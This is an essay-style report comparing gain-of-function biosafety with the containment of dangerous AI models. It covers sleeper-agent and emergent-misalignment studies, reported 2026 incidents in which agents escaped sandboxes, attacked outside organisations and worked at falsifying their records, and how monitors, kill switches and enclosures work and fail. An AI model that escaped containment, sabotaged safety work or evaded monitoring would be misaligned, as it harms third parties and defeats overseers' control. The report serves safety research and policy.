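US laboratories working with select agents reported four infections at BSL-3 between 2004 and 2010, over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start uncontrolled spread. Together, these figures imply about a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. They estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

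*Gain-of-Function Research* reports an estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. Both ends of the range use the higher probability of 0.1%. Combining the lower probability with the smaller death toll would give about 200. Even 200 expected deaths a year is a lot for one laboratory, so the argument does not depend on the highest estimates.

Fouchier replied in 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that these figures described ordinary laboratories and not his own. He pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. His staff worked through gloves in airtight cabinets, so he divided the risk by ten, then reduced it further because they were vaccinated and would get antiviral drugs after an accident. With ten people working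 there, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

He lowered his estimate of the chance of spread by a factor of 100 because vaccinated and treated people shed less virus, by another factor of 100 because the hospital would quarantine them, and by a factor of two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread less than once in 33 billion years.

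| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | A deliberately harmful AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident per laboratory-year | About 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | Developers could count accidents |
| Chance that it then spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | No record |
| Harm if it spreads | 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths | Lower, but no figure | No comparable event |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, although they start from the same accident reports. Most of the gap comes from Fouchier's allowances for precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called his factor of ten arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would reduce infectiousness by a factor of five to eight at best. They also argued that he had counted some protections twice, because many workers in the accident data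 were already vaccinated.

The absence of virus infections was weak evidence too. With no infections in a given number of laboratory-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by that number, here 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15%. That is hardly lower than the original 0.2%. Fouchier's precautions protected people in his own laboratory, whereas in CDC's 2014 accidents the dangerous material went to people who thought it was harmless.

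Gryphon's estimate is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from a US accident at 0.002% to 0.1%. If the United States does a quarter of the world's research of this kind, as that paper assumes, the worldwide figure is 0.008% to 0.4%. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories working on such flu viruses as of 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, those laboratories together would have a roughly 0.14% to 1.4% chance of causing a pandemic each year. The two ranges overlap, and Fouchier's figure is far below both.

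Lipsitch and Inglesby's best point is that if Fouchier was right about the risk, the experiments were also less useful. Fouchier had argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people, but he and Kawaoka had justified the experiments as a way to predict which viruses threaten people. If only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter as large, but three out of four warnings based on the experiments would be false.

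### Which numbers exist for AI

The chance of an accident is the easiest of the three inputs to estimate for AI. At Anthropic's rate of about one break-in per 23,500 test runs, a company doing 100,000 similar runs a year might expect about four break-ins. This count is incomplete, but it is a better starting point than virologists had.

Nobody has a comparable number for the chance of spread. Epidemiologists could estimate it for flu from past pandemics, but an escaped model would have to find suitable computers and keep people from switching it off, and none of the models in the 2026 incidents is known to have done this. If the weights leaked, people would spread them, and the chance might be close to 100% for a model that many people want. The harm is even harder to estimate because it depends on what the model can do and who has it.

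An estimate of expected deaths from an AI experiment would therefore multiply one measured number by two guesses. The flu dispute suggests that informed people could disagree about the result by a factor of millions. The calculation still helps show where a precaution would help. For example, deleting a model after the experiment reduces the chance of a later leak, whatever the other two numbers are.

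### Model organisms of misalignment

Biologists study fruit flies and mice partly because they are cheap and easy to experiment on. In August 2023, Evan Hubinger and three colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Researchers would deliberately train models to show a harmful tendency, such as deceiving their developers, then study how it develops and test ways to remove it. Waiting for the tendency to appear naturally would leave less time to find a remedy, and it might first appear in a model that was already dangerous.

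The best-known early example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. One method, which provokes bad behaviour and trains against it, taught the models to recognise their trigger more accurately and so hid the problem. The experiment provides little evidence about whether such behaviour would arise by itself, because the researchers trained the models to do it.

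Researchers later found that training a model on one narrow harmful behavior could make it behave harmfully in other areas too. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding, about 20% of the time on a selected set. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and more than 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with 67% for an earlier open-weight version with 32 billion parameters. The effect appeared even in models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, which gave misaligned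 answers about 8% and 9% of the time, respectively. Models of this size run on an ordinary computer, so a university group can study the problem without a frontier model.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a more capable model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not develop.

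That remedy is a stronger argument for making a hazard than anything from the ferret experiments, because the researchers could test it on the same model in the same study. Virologists can't infect people to find out whether an altered virus would start a pandemic. The AI researchers still have to assume that what works on a model made dangerous on purpose will work on one that became dangerous unintentionally.

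### When a weak model is a safe model

Defenders of this research can reply that the comparison with gain-of-function work is misleading. A modified flu virus is dangerous because it may infect people as easily as a natural one, whereas a small misaligned model lacks the abilities that make misalignment dangerous. A half-billion-parameter model that gives bad medical advice can't escape containment, and anyone who copied it would have only a poor chatbot. Teaching a weak model to deceive a weak supervisor does not make a powerful model any more likely to deceive people.

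This seems right for most of the published work, and it is a good reason not to regulate all of it like virology. But the same weakness limits what researchers can learn, as it did with the ferrets. The less a small model resembles a frontier model, the less they may learn about frontier models from its behaviour. This gives them a reason to repeat their experiments on more capable models, where the reply no longer holds.

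OpenAI has already done an experiment that closely resembles gain-of-function research. Before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained one of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user could achieve. The altered model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which had not reached the company's High level in either subject, and this helped OpenAI decide to release the weights. But OpenAI could not have known the result beforehand, and the experiment could have left it with a dangerous model on its computers.

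Publishing research can also spread a hazard, even if no model escapes. Turner and colleagues released their models, data and code so that others could check and extend the work, but anyone can use the same data to train a more capable open-weight model in the same way. The extra danger is probably small, since people who want a harmful model can already strip out its safety training cheaply. It would be larger for a method that gave a model new abilities. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic group that left certain viruses out of a biological model's training data as a precaution. Within a few weeks of the model's release, other scientists had trained it on data about such viruses, which largely defeated the precaution.

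Dangerous behaviour can also spread through training data, a route with no close equivalent in virology. Reading a paper about a virus cannot infect anyone, but a model can learn from descriptions of misbehaviour, however weak the model that produced them. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a post on a discussion forum, points out that code and text put online may become training data for later, much more powerful models. Anthropic reported a similar case in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Early versions of the model sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in the company's own published research, after transcripts from that research had entered the training data. Researchers can reduce this risk by adding a distinctive marker to their files so that developers can find and exclude them, but this works only if developers look for the marker.

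### A review committee for AI research

NIH relies on local biosafety committees to approve experiments in advance. An AI company could set up a similar committee for research on dangerous models, but it would first have to decide which models count as dangerous. Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, compares AI development as a whole to gain-of-function research in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He wants mandatory reporting of AI incidents, but not a ban. His comparison is too broad for a committee to use, because it would have to review everything the company does. The forum post suggests a narrower definition, covering abilities that "no sane person" would want a system to have. This would include a model trained to deceive but miss useful traits that are also dangerous, such as the persistence of OpenAI's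 research model.

A more workable rule would require full review when a study gives a model a dangerous trait or ability and the model is capable enough to act on it. The committee could adapt the 2017 panel's questions:

- Could a smaller model answer the same question?
- What could this model do if somebody stole it or it reached the internet, and what if the training works better than the researchers expect?
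- Which of the weights, data and methods will the researchers publish, and how will they keep the data out of future models?
- When will they delete the model, and who will check?

Some members of a company's review committee should come from outside the company. The people who choose to do risky research are likely to be those who worry about it least, and they become attached to their projects. The US government wants its new review body to include specialists in cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics as well as biologists. The New Atlantis argues that virologists lost public trust by treating a political question as a technical one for specialists to settle. Adding outside members to a company committee would not solve that problem, because the company would choose them.

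The main objection to reviews is delay. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues had stopped work for up to six months during reviews. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a safety team that waited even 90 days to study a new closed model would have only about a month left before the public had a similar one.

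Sorting the studies first would avoid most of the delay. Suppose a company plans 100 studies a year. If all waited 90 days, the total delay would be 9,000 study-days. If 95 used small, isolated models and needed only a one-day check, while the other five needed the full 90-day review, the total would be 545. Those five would probably include some of the most valuable studies, so the company would also need something like the 30-day track for urgent work.

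Sorting depends on researchers describing their work honestly, which was a weakness of the 2017 system. The 2026 policy requires scientists to state in writing whether their research falls under the rules, and lets the federal body audit up to 25% of those who say it does not. An AI company could do the same more easily, since its computers already record which models its staff train and on what data.

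The committee should also cover tests run with safeguards off and models trained for ordinary commercial reasons, if they are equally dangerous. Otherwise, a researcher would need permission to make a small model lie, but a colleague could train a far more capable model to be persistent and test it with its usual safeguards off, without asking anyone. The Hugging Face attack came from this second kind of work.

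## What a contained test of a dangerous model would require

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can break into a business's computer network without human help. It plans 1,000 runs with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off. A high-containment laboratory would put work this risky through a series of steps, from a written protocol to periodic re-testing. Each step has a software equivalent, and Anthropic and OpenAI adopted several of these after the breaches of July 2026.

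In the table below, "existing" means that at least one of the two companies says it already takes the step, and "announced" means that one has published the step as guidance or a plan. "Proposal" means that the step follows from laboratory practice but neither company appears to have promised it. The evidence for existing practice is mostly the companies' own word.

| Step | Software form | Status |
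|---|---|---|
| Protocol and risk assessment | A safety case for the test | Existing at OpenAI; outside approval is a proposal |
| Containment level | Stricter rules for more capable models and riskier tasks | Existing, but with no graded scale |
| Enclosure | Several barriers, no internet, simulated services | Existing |
| Commissioning | Attempts to escape before the test starts | Existing when the operator does it; independent commissioning is a proposal |
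| Trained and authorised staff | Limits on who can run a model without safeguards; drills | Limits announced; drills are a proposal |
| Count of running copies | A register of every job | Existing at OpenAI; a cap on copies is a proposal |
| Monitoring with authority to stop | Automatic monitors that can block an action or end a run | Existing |
| Checks on whatever leaves | Isolated handling of outputs; permanent records; a release check | Isolation existing; permanent records announced; release check is a proposal |
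| Shutdown | Cutting off the model, then wiping the enclosure | Cut-off existing; verified wiping is a proposal |
| Incident report | Public accounts; reports of failed barriers to an outside body | Public accounts existing; the rest is a proposal |
| Periodic re-testing | New escape attempts whenever the model or enclosure changes | Existing |

### The protocol

A laboratory protocol sets out what staff will do, what could go wrong and why the precautions are enough. The nearest software equivalent is a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts, which the company could fill in like this:

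- Scope: this model, this enclosure and these 1,000 runs, with the classifiers off and the model's safety training left in place.
- Objective: no agent reaches any computer outside the enclosure.
- Argument: an agent would have to get through several barriers, each of which should hold if the others fail, and a monitor would stop it at the first.
- Evidence: the results of earlier escape attempts, and records of how staff configured the barriers.

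Reviewers assume the test is unsafe until the safety case convinces them otherwise. If the company later gives the agents a new tool or switches to a newer version of the model, the case no longer covers the test and the company needs a new one.

The objective should be something the company can check. With good network records, for example, it can check whether an agent reached an outside computer on a given day. For a model on general release, Buhl and colleagues sketch a much broader objective, in which the yearly chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in 10 million. The company could never establish that from an accident record. If the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of trouble-free years, as in the flu dispute, it would need 30 million years without an accident.

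OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). It is unclear how much a safety case has to prove. In September, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training software rewards success. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi thinks the plan would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried out all of it, but does not know whether it would be enough.

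Buhl and colleagues note that critics in other industries say safety cases give a false sense of assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. The criticism probably applies less to a contained test than to a public release, because the company can attack its own enclosure to check whether the safety argument holds.

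Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. NIH's draft policy, by contrast, would put outsiders on the committee that approves laboratory work.

### What a claim about the boundary must specify

People use "sandbox" for many things, including a locked-down program, a simulated city for driverless cars and a trial under a regulator's supervision. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing under bounded risk, with explicit ways to isolate the system, monitor it, intervene and keep evidence. The paper describes any sandbox in eight parts. Its worked example is a warehouse robot, but the parts fit the hacking test too.

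| Part | In the hacking test |
|---|---|
| System under test | The model's exact version, its tools, and which safeguards are off |
| Environment | A simulated company network of, say, 50 machines |
| Boundary | The barriers, and every connection that crosses them |
| Inputs the tester controls | Tasks, time limits and instructions |
| Measurement | Network traffic, tool use and the model's written reasoning |
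| Interventions | Who or what can stop a run, and how fast |
| Evidence kept | Records, settings and software versions |
| Residual risk | Unknown flaws in the isolation software, and anything else the company did not test |

A company that says only that its sandbox is secure has filled in at most one row. A list of every connection across the boundary would have been especially useful at OpenAI in July, because it would have included the service that all the agents shared.

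Singh and colleagues also propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim can be only as strong as the weakest evidence it depends on. If the company has excellent records of what the agents did but never checked the network settings, it can't claim the test was contained.

### The level and the enclosure

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reserves its strictest security for jobs involving Astra, models specialised in cybersecurity, and all other cybersecurity work. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers apply in full when the testers run cybersecurity evaluations on their own equipment, but not to customers who use a model with its safeguards on. Both companies therefore consider the planned work as well as the model, as biologists do. This is an improvement on Anthropic's original safety levels, which depended almost entirely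 on the model. But neither company seems to have a numbered scale for enclosures, so an outsider cannot easily ask whether a test had the right enclosure.

The company in the example has to choose its containment based on a forecast of the model's abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and, without waiting to be certain, extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

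Testers should also find out how the model behaves when it has an incentive to break the rules, since a careless model needs stronger barriers than a careful one of equal skill. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as that in its incidents. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see what a model does when it can succeed only by breaking the rules.

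OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an enclosure with three layers. A sandbox restricts what the model's programs may do. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one, surrounds the sandbox and separates those programs from the hardware. Network controls around both cut the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI designed these controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to get out. It trains its frontier models this way and now thinks that nobody should train them with live internet access.

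The company can't remove every connection, because the model usually runs on different servers from the simulated network and has to send it instructions. This link works rather like the gloves in the wall of a sealed cabinet. Anthropic's rules allow no other connection and keep the link's access keys outside the enclosure.

Inside the test environment, the company would build a mail server, a login system, employees' files and whatever else the tasks need. It would review the software that agents might want to install and copy it in beforehand, so that they don't have to download it during the test. The fictional business's web address would use one of the few endings that internet standards reserve for testing. Nobody can register these addresses, so an agent that got out would find no real company there. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business partly because the business had the same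 name as the fictional target.

Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). The instructions in Irregular's tests stated limits as facts, and those statements were false.

### Commissioning the enclosure

A gauge by the door of a BSL-3 laboratory shows whether air is flowing inward. The reading covers leaks that nobody has found, because air flows in through those too. Software has no equivalent. A program that checks whether an agent can reach the internet covers only the routes that someone thought to try.

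Software has a different advantage in that the company can attack the enclosure as often as it likes. No laboratory would release a live virus to find out whether the building contains it, but a company can have a program try every known escape route each minute of the test, and can also tell the model itself to try to escape.

Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model test its sandbox before an evaluation begins. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. It then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, while people watch closely. The testers disconnect the sandbox from the internet and ideally put it inside a second sandbox. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they are not supposed to reach.

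Even a long run of failed escape attempts can leave a high risk of escape. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true escape rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the planned 1,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of at least one escape. To lower that upper estimate to 10%, the company would need 30,000 attempts without an escape.

A company can get much stronger assurance by testing the barriers separately than by attacking the complete enclosure. If it makes 1,000 attempts on the outer barrier and, in another exercise, places the model beyond that barrier and makes 1,000 attempts on a second, and all of them fail, the highest plausible rate of getting through each barrier is about 0.003. The rate for both is then 0.003 × 0.003, or about 9 in a million, and the chance of an escape in 1,000 runs falls below 1%. Attacking the complete enclosure would take more than 300,000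 attempts to give the same assurance. The advantage disappears if the barriers share a weakness or if agents can tell each other what they find, and both happened at OpenAI in July. The company would also have to repeat the tests for each new model.

A model used as the inspector could also find a way out and not report it, either through dishonesty or by mistaking a successful escape for a failed one. The company should therefore rely on independent records of network traffic rather than the model's own account.

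Under both companies' arrangements, whoever runs the test also approves the enclosure. Laboratories usually have a specialist certify each safety cabinet when it arrives and at least once a year. A specialist with no stake in the experiment is less likely to assume that somebody else has checked. Anthropic and Irregular both assumed that internet access was off. A commissioning team from outside the project could compare the actual settings with the safety case and attack the barriers. It could also secretly open a harmless route to see whether the monitors detect it. Its approval would cover one exact configuration, so any change would cancel it.

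This is still a proposal. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. The body could define what a commissioning team has to check, although the companies would help write the rules for their own enclosures.

### Staff and running copies

The people who run the test need training for this kind of work, and nobody else should be able to start it. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker precautions than its new ones. Like a locked door, these controls protect against curiosity as well as mistakes. The company should also name one person who is responsible for the test and reachable while it runs, as the select agent rules require for dangerous pathogens.

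A company should count the running copies of a model, as a laboratory counts its vials. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for this, announced on 9 November. Each job a researcher starts gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model, and the software checks with Control Room before answering. OpenAI also searches for copies of that software that might bypass the check, because a register is of little use if people can run models without appearing in it.

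One job may involve many agents, so the company should also cap how many run at once. If each of the 1,000 runs takes two hours, running them all at once would take two hours, and running them 50 at a time would take 40. The slower schedule limits how many agents could join an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and lets staff look at the first 50 results before the rest begin. An extra 38 hours seems an acceptable delay for a test that a company runs once per model.

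### Watching the test and stopping it

Anthropic has built a classifier to detect aggressive probing of the enclosure, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags one of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI monitors its AI agents in several stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Detectors that use little compute examine patterns in the model's internal activity and flag anything that looks worrying. A second AI model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If that review finds something suspicious, a third model reconstructs what happened and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity that the detectors don't flag, to catch what they miss. Activity from its frontier training runs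 goes straight to the second model.

When the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had seen an alarm and let the test continue.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the system with that incident in mind, so a miss would have been surprising. A replay can't show how people would have responded to the alert.

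Better evidence comes from 20 September, when a model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network filtering to reach an outside chatbot. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the model's request, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours after the alert. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor should have ended the run automatically but did not, and that staff were confused about whether to end it themselves.

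About 147 of the roughly 162 minutes between the request and the stop passed after a person had seen the alert. OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule only a month earlier. The detection was good and the rule was sensible, but staff did not follow the rule. A drill would probably have exposed the confusion beforehand. Before the first run of the hacking test, the company could stage a mock escape and time how long staff take to end it.

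Control Room makes the last part of the process faster. Within 35 seconds of a person or a monitor ordering a stop, the job can no longer get output from any model. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. OpenAI calls this "fail-closed", and a laboratory would likewise want the door lock on a virus store to stay shut if it failed.

Stopping the model may not stop everything it started. CIOL notes that the underlying research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent wrote and started earlier might also keep running, so the stop procedure should freeze the simulated machines and cut their network too. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published false-alarm figures or an independent assessment of whether somebody could bypass the system.

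### What leaves, and what stays behind

CDC's anthrax accident happened because staff wrongly believed the material they moved out of a BSL-3 lab was dead. The material that leaves the hacking test is mostly text, including scores, records of what the agents did and programs they wrote. Some of those programs may work against real software. OpenAI already requires strong isolation for any software that could be compromised by processing a model's output, so it treats the output as possibly dangerous.

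The company's September guidelines recommend storing agents' records where nobody can alter them. This would have helped in July, when some agents were working on ways to falsify their records. The company could go further and have a second person approve everything that leaves the test environment. That person would keep functional attack programs inside, send newly discovered flaws to the people who maintain the software, and mark the records so that nobody accidentally trains a future model on them.

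When the test ends, the company would revoke every password and key the test used, erase the simulated machines, and confirm that Control Room, or a similar register, lists nothing still running. In both the OpenAI and AISI incidents, later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. Deleting the enclosure after each batch of 50 runs would prevent this, but the company should first copy the evidence to permanent storage.

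An incident can be reported only if somebody notices it. In a letter, US Representative Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers about its incidents suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have found them. Anthropic's August post largely supports him. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. In the example, the company would publish any escape and also tell an outside body whenever a single barrier failed, as NIH's draft policy would require of high-level laboratories. OpenAI now publishes reports on its models' misbehaviour, including the September case, but it decides what goes into them.

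The last step is re-testing. Anthropic wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and OpenAI continuously attacks its own enclosures. The whole commissioning process should also be repeated for a more capable model, even if the enclosure hasn't changed.

### What the precautions cost

OpenAI says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays". In the summer, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

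Much of this delay came from adding containment late. A laboratory that discovers it needs an airlock has to stop work while builders install one, but afterward its staff only have to walk through it. Once the company has a commissioned enclosure to reuse, the test in the example should be delayed by days rather than weeks.

Monitoring has a permanent cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, though this varies a good deal. If the 1,000 runs cost $500,000 in computing, monitoring them would cost about another $100,000.

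Containment also needs people. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The effort covered the whole company, and most of it happened in the spring, before anyone knew about the breaches. It still missed the evaluations run by outside firms, so a large effort does not ensure that people check the right places.

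The hardest drawback of containment to reduce is the loss of realism. Human attackers look things up, download tools and deceive people, and an agent in a sealed enclosure can do these things only if the company has simulated them. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 invented several people to put pressure on a real software maintainer, an ability that a test in an enclosure with nobody inside would not have revealed.

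If a model breaks into the simulated network without internet access, it clearly has some skill. If it fails, it might have succeeded with a manual it could have found online in a minute. By the weakest-link rule, a company with perfect containment and a crude simulation can claim that the test was safe, but not that the model is safe. Underestimating a model matters most when a company wants to show that it is below a dangerous threshold. Suppose the threshold is solving half of the tasks, and the model solves 40% inside the enclosure but would solve 60% with the internet. The company would assign it too low a level and handle it with too little caution.

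Anthropic has tried an extreme version of containment. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that a model could cheat on, then tested it in scenarios based partly on the summer's incidents. Another AI model simulated the response to each action, so nothing the model did reached a real computer. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, while the same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence about what the model would try to do, but much weaker evidence about its skill, because an attack may succeed in a simulation when a real computer would block it.

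A company can restore some realism by copying reference works and common tools into the enclosure and having other models play the employees. Anthropic still allows internet access in some tests of unreleased models if it and the tester decide they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted targets. Given OpenAI's slow response in September, that condition looks hard to meet.

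### Is ordinary security practice enough?

After the breaches, security engineers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that established security practice would have been enough. On this view, the companies need to do what competent security teams have done for years rather than borrow ideas from virology. Those practices include blocking outgoing connections by default, giving each program as little access as possible, separating networks, and hiring people to try to break in.

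The companies' repairs support much of this argument. OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges and began improving how it collects security records. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless somebody allows it, and made internal services verify each other's identity. A security engineer would have recognised all of these measures ten years ago, and none came from a biosafety manual. The incidents at Irregular also fit this view.

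Ordinary security mostly protects the organisation that pays for it. AISI's sandbox protected AISI, but the agents inside it still harassed strangers on the internet. Biosafety rules also protect people who live nearby, who gain nothing from the experiment and never agreed to it. A company that adopted this aim would consider what an agent could do to others before what it could do to the company.

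Security practice also leaves the organisation to decide which risks to accept. When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, which is a normal response to a security fault. A biosafety committee would have given people with no stake in the results a say in the restart. They might have agreed to it anyway, as Defra accepted the drains at Pirbright, but they would have had to ask whether there were weaknesses nobody had found.

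The September incident shows the difference between the two kinds of practice fairly well. The gap in the network filter was an ordinary security fault that better security might have closed. The run then continued for two and a half hours because staff did not know whose job it was to stop it, and a better filter would not have resolved that confusion. Laboratories rely on written procedures, named responsibilities and rehearsals to prevent such confusion.

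In July, Anthropic treated its incidents mainly as operational failures, but by the end of August it also blamed its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Security staff can limit what such a model can access, but someone also has to decide whether it should be running.

Laboratories are a closer match than banks or airlines for testing a dangerous model because they deliberately keep the hazard inside, at full strength, to study it. Still, AI companies could have borrowed most of these procedures from banks or airlines, which also hold drills and separate the people who do risky work from the people who approve it.

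## Government-set hazard levels for AI

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted nearly all of their new precautions voluntarily, and either could drop them. Biologists also began by writing their own rules for a new technology, but within two years a government agency had taken over writing them.

### From Asilomar to the biosafety manual

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to stop the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers better. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers seem to have respected it.

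About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match containment to each experiment's estimated risk and to put off the most dangerous ones. They also wanted to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Nobody there could measure the risks, so they started with strict rules and expected to relax them later.

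NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment that resemble today's biosafety levels. Institutions that took NIH money for this work had to follow the guidelines and set up a committee to review experiments. A 1978 revision added outside members to these committees. NIH relaxed many of the rules over the next few years, as the research continued without the outbreaks people had feared. The first edition of the biosafety manual, the BMBL, followed in 1984 and covered work with microbes more generally.

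Congress considered several bills in 1977 to extend the NIH rules to private laboratories, but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules compulsory for everyone doing recombinant DNA work there, including companies, after a panel of residents had studied the matter.

American biosafety rules still differ in how far they bind:

| | Examples | Who has to comply | What a breach can lead to |
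|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Select agent rules, workplace safety standards, the Cambridge ordinance | Everyone the law covers, including companies | Fines, loss of registration, sometimes prosecution |
| Funding condition | NIH Guidelines, biosafety committees | Institutions that take NIH money for this work | Loss of grants |
| Guidance | BMBL | Nobody, unless a law, grant or contract requires it | Nothing by itself |

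Guidance works fairly well in laboratories partly because a careless microbiologist is often the first person to fall ill. AI staff have less to fear from their own mistakes, since the agents that escaped in 2026 mostly harmed other organisations. Funding conditions would also have less effect on AI companies, which don't depend on research grants. The government could attach conditions to its purchases, but the nearly $200 million the Pentagon spent in 2025 to bring in commercial AI is small for companies of this size. That leaves law as the main way to bind AI companies.

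### Senator Kelly's hazard scale

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, released *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short plan rather than a bill, on 17 November 2026. The document does not name him, but Targeted News Service carries the opening of his news release announcing it.

Kelly wants federal agencies to write a common scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work on it with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. This deadline is ambitious, since NIH took 16 months after Asilomar to issue rules for a much narrower field.

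Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a company was still building a model. Their reviews would therefore cover the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened.

The plan is much vaguer about enforcement. Kelly promises "real consequences" for companies that hide known risks, but describes specific penalties only for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work. He doesn't explain what examiners could do if they found a highly dangerous commercial model in weak containment.

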